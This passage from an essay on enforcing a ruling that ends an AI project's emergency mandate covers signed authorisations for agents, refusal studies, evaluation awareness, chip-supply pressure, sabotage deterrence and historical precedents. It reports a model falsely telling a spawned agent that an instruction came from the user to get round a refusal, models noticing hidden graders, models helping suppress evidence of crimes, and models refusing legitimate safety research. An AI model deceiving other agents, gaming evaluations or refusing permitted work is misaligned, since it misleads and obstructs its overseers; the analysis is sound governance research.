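Suppose an AI agent is managing a large training run that must stop by 4 March 2031 under the illustrative order described earlier. That day, the project's director writes to the agent that the court had no jurisdiction, the ruling is void, and the run should continue.

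The agent has to know that its permission to do this work comes from a mandate, and which body can end that mandate. It should learn this in training, because the director is unlikely to mention it. The agent can easily check whether the order covers this run by counting operations. Finding out about the ruling is harder, because the holder controls what the agent sees and could disconnect it from the internet or feed it invented news.

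A digital signature would make a ruling hard to forge, but the holder could still withhold the message from the agent. A safer design would let the agent train only while it can verify a current authorisation signed by the ruling body, much as a licensed chip would, so a holder that blocked the messages would stop its own project.

The agent should give little weight to the director's opinion of the ruling. The holder accepted this body's authority to end the mandate when it took the mandate on, so the ruling stands until the body, or an appeal court named in the mandate, suspends it. The agent does not have to decide whether the judges reasoned well. Its decision would be much harder if the holder replaced the judges, as Fiji's president did in 2009, and the new judges withdrew the ruling. The mandate could guard against this by giving the signing keys to officials in several countries.

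| What reaches the agent | A reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The signed ruling, with the director's claim that it is void | Save the run, pause it and explain why |
| News of a ruling, but no signed copy | Ask for the signed copy and start no new run |
| The director's claim that an appeal has suspended the ruling | Stay paused until a signed suspension arrives |
| A signed suspension from the appeal court | Resume |
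| Nothing from the ruling body since the renewal date | Stop after a grace period |

Signatures matter because current models are too willing to accept claims of authority, and sometimes invent such claims themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. In one internal incident, a subordinate agent refused to post a code review without direct orders from the user, reasoning that a message from another agent was not consent. Fable 5.1 started a new agent and falsely told it that the instruction came from the human user, but a safety check blocked the attempt. Such workarounds occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses that Anthropic monitored, but they could still be numerous among the millions of agents a holder would have.

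Pausing is a mild response, since a saved run can resume where it stopped. The agent could also ask the director to take the dispute to the ruling body, or consult a lawyer, while it keeps medical services running. If the mandate sets up a reporting channel, the agent could report the instruction there. If it reported without an agreed channel and had misunderstood the situation, it might leak real secrets. It should not delete the weights or secretly sabotage the run, because then even honest operators could not trust it.

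How sure the agent should be that the ruling is valid and covers its work before it stops depends on the job. Suppose a day of unlawful training does ten times as much harm as a day lost by mistake. The agent should then pause if it sees more than a one in eleven chance (about 9%) that the ruling is valid and covers the run. For a system that is blocking a cyberattack, stopping by mistake might be fifty times as bad as continuing by mistake, so the agent should stop only if it is at least 98% sure.

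### Whether current models refuse

Martorell and colleagues wrote 576 requests for help with shifting power and sent them to 24 models, half of them American and half Chinese. On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of requests to take power from someone without gaining any, and 23.6% of requests to take power from someone for oneself. They refused this last kind of request 13.8% of the time when the loser was an individual and 41.3% when it was a whole society.

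A low refusal rate is not always a fault, because some of these requests are ordinary ambitions, such as a promotion that would displace one's boss. The requests also specified no method, so a model had no illegal act to object to. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning, and models might behave differently with it on. Even so, the models gave at least some help with more than half of the requests to take power from a society. The odds of refusing a power grab roughly doubled when the requester claimed to be an AI agent, which matters for a project full of AI agents.

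In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested plainly authoritarian requests, such as building a mass surveillance system or hiding safety problems from inspectors. In March 2026 he put 138 scenarios to five models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. When Hall asked for routine changes to programs whose own files made their purpose obvious, such as a repair to a social credit database, all five models complied almost every time.

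A holder who kept emergency control in breach of the order would mostly ask the AI agent for routine work, such as restarting a failed machine or fixing a data file. These requests look the same before and after the ruling, so the agent has to know what the whole project is for to tell that the work supports a breach.

Some newer models resist much more often. *The Alignment Tax*, from Live in the Future, reports that Claude Fable 5 resisted in 22 of 24 cases on a later coding test in which the requests escalate over several turns, but the Chinese model GLM 5.2 resisted in only one of 21. A holder could give the forbidden work to whichever capable model refuses least.

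The holder would also write the standing instructions that a model reads before every task. *AuAu* (2026) found that a simple authoritarian instruction of this kind greatly increased authoritarian tendencies, and that only two of 17 models were robust to it. Persistent pressure may also overcome refusal. *Open source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks* (2026) tested 11 open models in a version of Milgram's obedience experiment, with sustained pressure from an authority.

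AI agents have also done poorly in tests of whether they obey the law. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* describes agents in a simulated business with email, customer records and a telephone. They received instructions that would normally be harmless but in this context required them to break the EU's AI Act or its data protection law. The agents did not reliably comply with either law, even when told to.

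### When a model recognises a test

These results may overstate how often models would refuse in a real case. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested whether 16 models would help a company suppress evidence of crimes. Most did, and very often reasoned explicitly that they were covering up a crime. Four models from Anthropic and OpenAI consistently behaved well, but the scenario was based on an Anthropic experiment, so those four may have been trained on similar examples or recognised that they were being tested.

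Familiarity may also have improved Fable 5's score on Hall's test. Hall published the scenarios, and Anthropic now uses the test to both train and evaluate its models, according to his newsletter, Free Systems. He wants future scenarios to be secret.

Researchers at Anthropic acknowledge that a model may behave differently if it recognises an evaluation. The company's September system card estimates that Mythos 5.1 referred to a hidden grader in around 5% of alignment-related episodes at the end of training. This counts only what the model wrote down, so it could have considered a grader more often.

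The holder could exploit this by telling the model that the ruling is part of a test. The claim would be plausible, because a message in which a court ends an AI monopoly and the director calls the judgment void looks like something a researcher invented.

The ruling body could run drills by sending a real signed order, a few times a year and without warning, to pause a live training run for an hour. Inspectors could record whether the run stopped. An agent that suspected a drill would have no reason to act differently, because it would have to pause in either case. Drills would find broken software and agents that ignore signatures. They would be less useful for predicting how the holder would respond to a real ruling, since a holder that tolerates an hour's pause may fight a permanent one.

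### Retraining and successors

Anyone who has the weights can cheaply retrain a model to stop refusing, as Patell and Guest note. A holder may not need to retrain it, because developers make versions without safeguards for their own use. Anthropic's system card describes a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1 that the company used to test dangerous capabilities. The mandate should require the holder to declare every such version and keep it on isolated computers that inspectors can visit.

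Models also help build their successors, and a successor might not refuse. Patell and Guest consider a rule under which each model helps build its successor only if the successor will also refuse and will apply the same rule. They expect this to be extremely difficult, because developers cannot yet reliably steer even one model's behaviour.

The refusal could weaken by accident when a new model replaces an old one. In July 2026 Anthropic found that Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model it had tested. Mythos 5.1, which followed in September, cooperated somewhat more readily, though nobody had intended that. Anthropic replaced its top model twice in the five months after June 2026. At that rate, there would be about ten new models during a two-year mandate. If each had a 90% chance of inheriting the refusal intact, the refusal would have a 35% chance of surviving all ten replacements.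 Inspectors would therefore have to test every new model before the holder used it, and the holder would have to keep an older model that passed.

### Objections to AI that can refuse

An AI system that can refuse a government has some political power over it. When Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, Hegseth, quoted by Hall, called this an attempt to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Hall also describes a more general worry that a company whose models judge official requests could put itself above the elections and courts through which people already govern themselves. A request may be ordinary administration or the start of repression, depending on facts unavailable to the model. A model's mistake could also do more damage than one soldier misjudging an order, because it could stop a whole department.

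O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and their co-authors reply that law is a more legitimate standard for AI than values chosen by a developer. A mandate requires even less judgement, because the agent only has to recognise a decision by a body that the holder itself accepted, much as a bank clerk recognises an order to freeze an account. An agent that obeys the holder and keeps training after the ruling also takes a side, because it settles the dispute in the holder's favour. This reply seems right for a clear order, but it is weaker if the holder reopens the project under another name. The agent should refer such cases to the standing panel. The grantors should also write the rule, rather than the developer.

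Refusal can also conflict with keeping AI correctable. People need to be able to stop and retrain a system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and a model that disobeys its operator for a good reason might also do so for a bad one. Patell and Guest concede that a refusal designed to survive every later change would deliberately suppress correctability, which many researchers consider essential for preventing accidents. Refusals can also hinder safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and confirmed no sabotage, but two Claude models frequently refused to take part in safety research.

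One answer is that an AI can refuse to work without resisting correction. Anthropic takes this view in its constitution, under which Claude may object openly but should not lie, commit sabotage, or resist being shut down or retrained. But a holder of emergency control who is free to retrain the model could train it not to refuse. Splitting the authority would reduce this conflict. The holder's safety staff could switch the model off at any time, but changing whom it obeys would require signatures from other parties to the mandate. This arrangement depends on chips that reliably reject unsigned training runs.

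The remaining objection is that the law itself can be bad. An AI system that followed every current law would have obeyed the Fijian decrees that barred legal challenges to the government. A system that followed the law as it stood on the day emergency control was granted would have ignored those decrees, but it would also ignore later reforms that everyone wanted. Patell and Guest warn that a technique for locking good principles into AI indefinitely could lock in malicious ones just as well.

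O'Keefe gave part of the reply in a 2022 post, *Law-Following AI 1*, arguing that AI need only follow a defined set of rules, not all laws. A mandate could have a single rule, that agents must stop any work the ruling body has ended. The parties that granted the mandate could amend it together, and it could lapse when inspections end, in March 2036 under the illustrative order. A mistaken ruling might still halt a project the world needs, but the ruling body could reverse it the next day, and the agents would resume from the saved run.

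## Pressure from chip suppliers and other states

A holder of emergency control still needs supplies from abroad, above all chips, even if all its staff and AI systems obey it. Other governments could withhold these supplies, build up their own computing power, or attack the holder's data centres.

### Who makes the chips

A few companies dominate each step in making an AI chip. Nvidia, an American designer, accounts for about two thirds of the AI computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Like most designers, Nvidia owns no chip factories and sends its designs to TSMC, which makes nearly all the world's advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC also packages each chip with high-bandwidth memory, which holds a model's weights while the model runs. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the circuits, and only ASML in the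 Netherlands makes them.

| Step | Who controls it | What an American holder could fall back on |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands), with German lenses and lasers | Machines already in American factories, while spare parts last |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | TSMC's plants in Arizona, and Intel |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Micron, which has made most of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan |
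| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon (United States) | Its own companies |

Epoch AI found that these four designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. Suppliers that embargoed the United States would therefore lose nearly all their customers for these products.

### What supplier states could threaten

MacAskill's note for Forethought lists threats that other countries could make to get the United States to share an AGI project instead of building one alone. He concedes many of them look very unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently once they believe AGI is close and that they could lose all influence. He thinks the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would keep most of the control in a shared project. An order to end a mandate requires giving up much more, so the threats behind it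 have to be credible.

The quickest way for other states to apply pressure would be to stop shipping finished chips. Taiwan could do this immediately, but it relies on American weapons, and perhaps on American forces if China invades. South Korea and Japan could withhold memory and chip-making materials, but both host American troops for protection. The Netherlands has somewhat more freedom to act. Refusing to sell new lithography machines would take years to have an effect, but refusing to service existing ones could reduce chip output much sooner. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch manufacturer ASML could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. It might be able to do the same to machines in Arizona.

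The United States could retaliate. ASML makes its machines' light sources in San Diego, and chip designers almost everywhere use American software. The United States also claims legal control over many foreign products made with American technology. It has already used its influence to keep ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China.

MacAskill also suggests that suppliers could threaten to sell to China instead. The threat would worry the US government, but carrying it out would strengthen the neighbour that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan fear most, and China might want an AI monopoly of its own. If supplier countries closed their markets to the holder's AI, this would hurt a company, but a tax-funded government project could bear the loss for longer. The Netherlands and Germany could not impose such a ban alone, because the European Union sets their trade policy. They could recall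 their citizens from the project, subject to the limits already described for withdrawing foreign staff.

Another threat is to build a rival project, an "Airbus for AGI". Airbus, the European aircraft maker, began in 1970 and did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. A rival AI project would need to catch up far sooner.

Some countries could threaten cyberattacks, missile strikes or war. Of the other eight founders in MacAskill's draft treaty, only Britain has nuclear weapons, and it leases the missiles that carry them from a stock it shares with the United States. A serious military threat against an American holder would have to come from China or Russia.

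The most usable threats are therefore to withhold memory, fabrication and machine servicing. Several suppliers would need to act together, since the United States could easily punish one acting alone. A Chinese holder would be much more vulnerable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that share could be about 1% by 2028.

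### The chips a holder already has

An embargo stops new chips from reaching the holder but leaves it with the chips it already has. Suppose it has 60 of the world's 100 units of compute on the day of the order, and every new chip goes to someone else. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the world would have 260 units after one year and 676 after two. The holder would still have 60, so its share would fall from 60% to 23% and then 9%.

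The decline could be slightly faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and projects similar growth in 2026.

But other countries may be unable to buy or house all the new chips. Since 2022, countries other than the United States have received only 28% of AI compute. If an American holder were under embargo and buyers elsewhere still took 28% of the planned output, the holder's share of AI compute would be 41% after one year and 23% after two. The embargo would take twice as long to have the same effect as it would if those countries bought all the chips.

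The holder can also get more work from each chip. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work. Some of that gain may have come from newer chips, which an embargoed holder couldn't buy. But a holder with AI that can do research might improve its methods much faster than anyone has so far. The last row below covers the case where the holder triples the useful work per chip each year, while rivals that closed their projects for the mandate make no progress.

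| Assumption | Holder's share after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| World compute grows 2.6-fold a year, and others get every new chip | 23% | 9% |
| World compute triples each year, and others get every new chip | 20% | 7% |
| Growth would be 2.6-fold, but others take only 28% of new chips | 41% | 23% |
| As in the first row, but the holder triples the work per chip each year | 47% of useful work | 47% of useful work |

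A chip embargo might change very little in its first months. By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, but Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million were running, assuming installation takes three months. A holder with a similar backlog of uninstalled chips could increase its working compute by a quarter after deliveries stopped. Its existing chips would also stay useful for years. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading AI chip's release and the last frontier model that a developer trained on it.

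China's experience suggests that even a long embargo may have only a modest effect on AI capability. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, yet Chinese models are still only months behind American ones. Smuggling helped China keep up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of China's AI compute, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An American holder would start with far more chips than China had and might not need to smuggle any.

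### Rare earths in 2025

In 2025 China used its control of a different supply, rare earths, to change American policy within months. It refines about 90% of the world's supply of these metals, which manufacturers use in the strong magnets inside motors and missiles. On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets containing them. Many factories had only small stocks, and Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week in May because it had too few magnets.

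On 12 May the two countries agreed in Geneva to reduce their tariffs. The American rate on most Chinese goods fell from 145% to 30%, but the magnets still arrived slowly. The United States then blocked sales to China of chip-design software, ethane and jet-engine parts. At talks in London in June, China promised to approve magnet exports, and the United States later lifted the new restrictions. In July the US government also agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, which it had stopped in April. Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked this decision to the magnet deal.

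China tried again in October, after the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. New Chinese rules would have required licences even for some foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, with special scrutiny of advanced chips. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. He met President Xi Jinping on 30 October, and China suspended the October rules for a year. In return, the United States suspended its extended restrictions and new port fees on Chinese ships for a year. It also dropped the threatened tariff and halved an existing 20% tariff linked to fentanyl. China promised to buy soybeans but kept the licensing system from April.

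The London deal is a fairly clear case of a supplier getting a great power to withdraw export controls, although both rare earths and the harm tariffs were doing to American businesses contributed to these concessions.

A carmaker needs new magnets for every car, but a data centre can keep running on the chips it has. It needs a constant supply of electricity, which the United States produces itself. The American concessions were also easy to reverse, while giving up control of the most capable AI would be much harder to undo.

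The United States also began to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine. If a chip supplier threatened the holder of emergency control years before the mandate ended, the holder would have time to reduce its dependence on that supplier too.

### Deterrence by sabotage

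If withholding supplies is too slow, other states could try to damage the AI project itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers would not let a rival build a monopoly on superintelligence, because the rival could threaten their survival whether it controlled the AI or lost control of it. They would disable the project before it succeeded, and that prospect would deter anyone from trying. The theory is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, echoing mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

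The attacks would escalate if the milder ones failed. Spies would begin by breaking into developers' phones and workplace chats. Hackers or bribed employees could then secretly corrupt the training data, alter the weights or make chips fail more often. Training is unpredictable even without sabotage, so engineers might blame ordinary faults. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants would come next, followed by missile strikes on data centres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

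They also think a project could not protect itself at a reasonable cost. Hypersonic missiles can reach any data centre above ground. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The longer construction would also give rivals more opportunities for sabotage.

The theory requires rivals to judge when a project has become too dangerous, which is difficult. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of its capabilities are often wrong. A mandate would make the timing clearer. Other states could promise to leave the project alone until the ruling body ended the mandate, and treat the project's failure to meet a deadline in the order as grounds for sabotage.

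By then, however, the holder would already have a finished model. Sabotage can ruin a training run, but rivals may not know about every copy of a finished model's weights. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also warns that better security could make covert sabotage impossible. Rivals could then threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. A holder with the best AI in the world would probably reach that level of security first.

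*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to explain why the comparison with nuclear deterrence may fail. A state considering a nuclear first strike needs a prize worth more than

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here I is the cost of the attempt, D is the damage if the enemy retaliates, and π is the chance of destroying its weapons before it can. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is at least about 122. If the chance of success is only 10%, the prize has to be at least 9,100. It is therefore very hard to gain from attacking an enemy whose weapons are likely to survive. The paper argues that the loser of an AI race could not retaliate in this way, because the winner would dominate it in every field.

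Nuclear-armed states that fall behind might still have their missiles, as sceptics of decisive advantage argue. The theory of Hendrycks and colleagues also depends on stopping the winner early, not on retaliating afterwards. But the objection is stronger when a holder of emergency control defies a ruling, because other states have let it build its lead undisturbed.

Rendall and his co-authors doubt that China or the United States would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, but they don't rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a state might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A ruling would not make a strike lawful, because the UN Charter permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, which the United States, China and Russia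 can each veto.

Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, is the best-known target of sabotage and strikes of this kind. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges, and Iran replaced them. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants. Afterwards, international inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Copies of a model's weights would be far easier to hide than uranium.

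Sabotage might interrupt a forbidden training run in the weeks after an order, and perhaps persuade a holder that wanted to keep training to let inspectors in, but it is very unlikely to make the holder give up a model it already had.

### Off-switches held by many states

States could agree on a way to stop the computers without hacking or bombing them. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly suggest joint off-switches. Under a more detailed proposal from 2026, an international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced chips at a few sites and develop AI there. If a member state broke the rules, the organisation could cut off its access to the best models and eventually to most compute. The member states would separately hold remote off-switches for the chips, and about 30% of the states acting together could use them.

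The same minority could also use the switches to shut down the organisation's data centres if one country captured it or its managers refused to obey a ruling. For this to work, the states would have to control the switches through a system that the organisation doesn't run. As a last resort, a state with suitable weapons could destroy the sites, which the proposal would put far from cities for this reason.

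A powerful holder would find it hard to block a shutdown with bribes or threats if only a small share of the members had to approve it. If any nine of 30 members could shut the chips down, the holder would need at least 22 to refuse. If a shutdown needed two thirds of the members, 11 refusals would be enough to block it. Small states would also be safer acting in a group. In some cryptographic schemes, a group's signature is the same whichever members produced it, so the holder could not use it to tell which members to punish.

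As with other shared keys, a low threshold makes blackmail easier, though the proposal allows a higher threshold, possibly above half. Like the kill switches in MacAskill's draft treaty, these switches may fail if the holder can disconnect them. The leading AI powers would have to put most of their compute under this system while they were still strong enough to refuse.

### Namibia

The closest precedent for an international body ending a mandate against its holder's wishes is Namibia, then called South West Africa. South Africa captured the territory from Germany in the First World War. In 1920 the League of Nations gave South Africa a mandate to govern it for the benefit of its people. After the League dissolved in 1946, the United Nations refused to let South Africa annex the territory, but South Africa stayed and introduced apartheid there.

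On 27 October 1966 the UN General Assembly voted 114 to two to end South Africa's mandate over South West Africa, now Namibia. South Africa ignored the decision and never let in the council that the Assembly created to run the territory. In June 1971 the International Court of Justice advised, by 13 votes to two, that South Africa was there illegally and had to leave. It also said, by 11 votes to four, that other states must not treat South African rule there as lawful. South Africa rejected the opinion. Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990, more than 23 years after the Assembly's vote.

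The delay was so long partly because Britain, France and the United States protected South Africa. They had investments there and saw it as an ally against communism. Only the Security Council could impose trade sanctions binding on every UN member, and on one day in April 1981 the three countries vetoed four resolutions on sanctions over Namibia. The council did impose an arms embargo in 1977, mainly because of apartheid, and South Africa responded by expanding its own arms industry.

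South Africa also found ways to appear cooperative. In 1978 it accepted in principle a UN plan for supervised elections. That December it held its own election in Namibia without SWAPO, the main independence movement. No other country recognised the local governments it set up. From 1981 the United States said South Africa's withdrawal should be linked to the departure of Cuban troops from neighbouring Angola, which gave South Africa another reason to wait.

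The pressure on South Africa to leave Namibia grew during the 1980s. SWAPO had been fighting a guerrilla war since 1966, and South African forces were also fighting in Angola. In 1985 foreign banks stopped renewing many of their loans to South Africa. The US Congress imposed sanctions in 1986, overriding President Reagan's veto. The arms embargo made it hard for South Africa to replace lost aircraft, and in 1988 Cuba moved thousands more troops towards the Namibian border. That December South Africa agreed to carry out the UN plan, and Cuba agreed to withdraw about 50,000 troops from Angola.

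Historians disagree about how much the fighting, the financial pressure and the end of the Cold War each contributed, but South Africa left when staying had become expensive and leaving would remove the Cubans from Angola. It kept Walvis Bay, Namibia's main port, until 1994. In the two-date model, H fell while S and R rose. The UN's rulings could not produce these changes, but they gave other countries a reason to refuse recognition and kept independence on the agenda.

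South Africa's military position weakened over those 23 years, whereas an AI holder's lead could grow every month. The holder might also have a Security Council veto, which South Africa never had. So enforcement would have to rely on pressures that work within months and don't need the council's approval.

### How pressure can backfire

Foreign pressure can turn people inside the country against the ruling. In May 1987, seven months after the US Congress imposed sanctions, white South Africans re-elected the government by a large majority, and a party even more committed to apartheid replaced the liberals as the main opposition. Unrest in the black townships and other issues also influenced the vote, but the sanctions had not made white voters more willing to give up power. During the years of isolation, South Africa also built six nuclear weapons, which it later dismantled.

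The staff of an AI project might react the same way. An engineer who would have refused to defy a court may keep working if foreign hackers are attacking her data centre, because refusing would now look like helping the enemy. In the earlier example of 100 staff, foreign attacks that cut each person's chance of refusing from 70% to 50% would turn a nearly certain success into a nearly certain failure. An attack would also give the holder a new emergency to cite as a reason for staying in control.

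The greater danger is war. Rendall and colleagues warn that secret cyberattacks could impair a state's forces without its knowledge, so that both sides enter a crisis expecting to win. Much of the chip supply comes from Taiwan, where China and the United States could already come into conflict. If Taiwan withheld chips from an American holder, the island could lose American protection just as China had more reason to seize its chip factories.

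An embargo can also lead the target to fight before its stocks run out. In the summer of 1941 the United States, which supplied about 80% of Japan's oil, cut it off to make Japan stop expanding in Asia. Japan had oil reserves for perhaps two years. Its leaders decided not to wait until they were too weak to fight, and attacked Pearl Harbor that December. A holder that expected its share of the world's compute to fall from 60% to 9% in two years would have a similar reason to use its advantage early. It would have less reason if it could trust the suppliers to resume deliveries once it obeyed the order.

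## Making compliance safe for the holder and choosing the order of pressures

A threat gives the holder a reason to obey only if the holder believes that obeying will end it. Strong states that try to coerce others succeed only about a third of the time, according to Brown University's *The Art of Coercion*, which summarises a book by the political scientist Reid Pauly. He argues that targets often expect punishment even if they comply. The book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, calls this an assurance dilemma, because making a threat more severe and believable also makes it harder to trust the coercer to stop. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* adds that a reputation for restraint helps, which is a reason to choose enforcers that have kept past promises not to punish those who comply.

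A holder of emergency control may fear that obeying the order could send its leaders to prison, let a rival seize the lead, or allow the original danger to return. Each fear needs its own remedy, since a president with full immunity may still refuse to hand over the AI if he expects a hostile state to build a better one within months.

### What happens to rulers who leave

Unpopular rulers used to be able to retire abroad. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines went to Hawaii, and Idi Amin of Uganda settled in Saudi Arabia. In *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, Krcmaric (2018) compared rulers who had presided over mass atrocities with those who had not. Before 1998, both groups went into exile at almost the same rate. Since then, the rulers responsible for atrocities have been about six times less likely to go.

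In 1998 governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court, and British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, in London. Krcmaric, in *The Price of Justice*, uses the arrest to test how rulers respond when they suddenly have more to fear abroad, and concludes that guilty ones cling to power and gamble on recovering their position. Other changes may have contributed, for instance if friendly governments became choosier about whom they took in. Exile also remains possible if the host is powerful enough. Bashar al-Assad of Syria, one of Krcmaric's examples of a ruler who would not leave, fled to Moscow in December 2024 as rebels took his capital.

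A ruler who expects a safe exit has less reason to behave well in office. Immunity for the leaders of an AI project should therefore cover running the project under the mandate, but not killing people or using the AI to spy on political opponents.

A promise of immunity is also time-inconsistent. The other parties have good reason to make the promise while the leader controls the AI, but once he has handed over control, they gain little by protecting him, and voters may demand a trial.

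In the two-date model, this doubt can change whether the holder obeys. On the day of the grant, obeying was worth only 5 more to him than defying. Suppose that safety from prosecution accounts for 40 of the 60 that leaving was worth. If he sees only an even chance that the promise will hold, leaving is worth 20 less to him, so he defies the order. He would obey only if he were at least 87.5% sure the promise would hold.

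Past deals give leaders reason to doubt that a promise of safety will last. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, accepted asylum in Nigeria in August 2003, although a UN-backed court had already indicted him. In March 2006 Liberia's new president, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, asked Nigeria to hand him over, and Nigeria gave him up. The court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

Yemen kept its promise of immunity to President Ali Abdullah Saleh, but the deal still went badly. Parliament granted the immunity in January 2012, and Saleh left office the next month. He stayed in the country, kept the loyalty of much of the army, and in 2014 helped the Houthi rebels take the capital. A leader who gives up an AI project but keeps its engineers and a copy of the weights could attempt something similar.

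### The Gambia, 2016–2017

Yahya Jammeh had ruled the Gambia for 22 years when he lost the election of 1 December 2016 to Adama Barrow, with 39.6% of the vote to Barrow's 43.3%. *ECOWAS and the Restoration of Democracy in The Gambia* (Hartmann 2017) recounts that Jammeh conceded on television and said he would return to his farm. On 7 December *The Guardian* published an interview in which Fatoumata Jallow-Tambajang, a leading figure in Barrow's coalition, said the new government would stop Jammeh from leaving the country and prosecute him within a year. Two days later Jammeh withdrew his concession and demanded a new election.

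According to Hartmann, many observers think the threat of prosecution changed Jammeh's mind. Jammeh himself cited errors in the count, which the electoral commission had corrected on 5 December without changing the winner.

The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), a regional organisation that includes the Gambia, sent four presidents to persuade Jammeh to step down. Their leader, Johnson Sirleaf, was unlikely to reassure him because she had got Taylor back from Nigeria. The visit failed. On 17 December ECOWAS put troops on standby and authorised them to intervene if Jammeh did not step down. Within days a spokesman for Barrow's coalition said that Barrow would treat Jammeh as a former head of state and ask his advice (*Gambia's Jammeh does not face prosecution on leaving office*), but Jammeh still refused to go.

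On 17 January, two days before Barrow's inauguration, Jammeh declared a state of emergency. He cited foreign interference in the election, according to DW's *Gambia's Jammeh declares state of emergency* (2017). The National Assembly approved the emergency until 17 April and extended its own term by 90 days, as Africanews' *Yahya Jammeh declares three month state of emergency in Gambia* (2017) reports.

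The next day, troops from five countries, most of them Senegalese, began moving to the border, and ships blockaded the coast. On 19 January Barrow took the oath of office at the Gambian embassy in Senegal, and some troops crossed into the Gambia. They soon halted so that the presidents of Mauritania and Guinea could try again to negotiate. By then Jammeh's army chief had pledged loyalty to Barrow. Jammeh agreed to leave and flew into exile on 21 January, 43 days after he had withdrawn his concession.

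The *Joint Declaration by the Economic Community of West African States*, issued by ECOWAS, the African Union and the United Nations, sets out the terms of Jammeh's exit. The three organisations promised to work with the new government to protect Jammeh, his family, his officials and their lawful property, and to let him return whenever he chose. In the last paragraph, ECOWAS promised to halt its military operations, so Jammeh could end the threat by leaving. He had turned down vague reassurance in December, when the troops were still in their barracks. He accepted the written terms after the troops had crossed the border.

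The military threat worked for reasons that would not apply to a powerful AI holder. Hartmann notes that the Gambian army had only about 1,200 people, that Jammeh had no foreign ally, and that Nigeria and Senegal were clearly willing to act. ECOWAS also had a treaty that allowed it to intervene. It had made a similar threat against Laurent Gbagbo of Côte d'Ivoire in 2010, but he had a much stronger army and some sympathy abroad. French and UN forces did most of the fighting in the end.

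The assurances to Jammeh soon looked weaker. Within days of his departure, Barrow chose Jallow-Tambajang as vice-president, according to DW's *Gambia's new president names female VP* (2017). The new government had not signed the declaration, and The Point's *Joint declaration proves no agreement with Jammeh* (2020) notes that nobody had signed a concrete agreement on his return. In December 2024 ECOWAS itself approved a special court for crimes committed under his rule (Newsday, 2024). The court got its first prosecutor in April 2026 but still needs reliable funding, according to The Point's *Gambia's Special Tribunal needs funding to deliver justice, Justice Minister tells ICC*.

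Foreign authorities have also acted. The United States seized a Maryland mansion that Jammeh had bought with public money, and in September 2026 it announced that about $2.5 million from the sale would go to his victims, according to Transparency International's *US returns $2.5 million to The Gambia from confiscated assets*. On 1 December 2026 a Swiss appeal court sentenced his former minister Ousman Sonko to life imprisonment for crimes against humanity (*Life sentence for Sonko* (2026)).

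None of this clearly broke the declaration, which protected only lawful property and could not bind a Swiss judge. Jammeh's victims have a strong claim to justice, but a future ruler who gets a similar offer can see how little this one guaranteed.

### Immunity that is harder to withdraw

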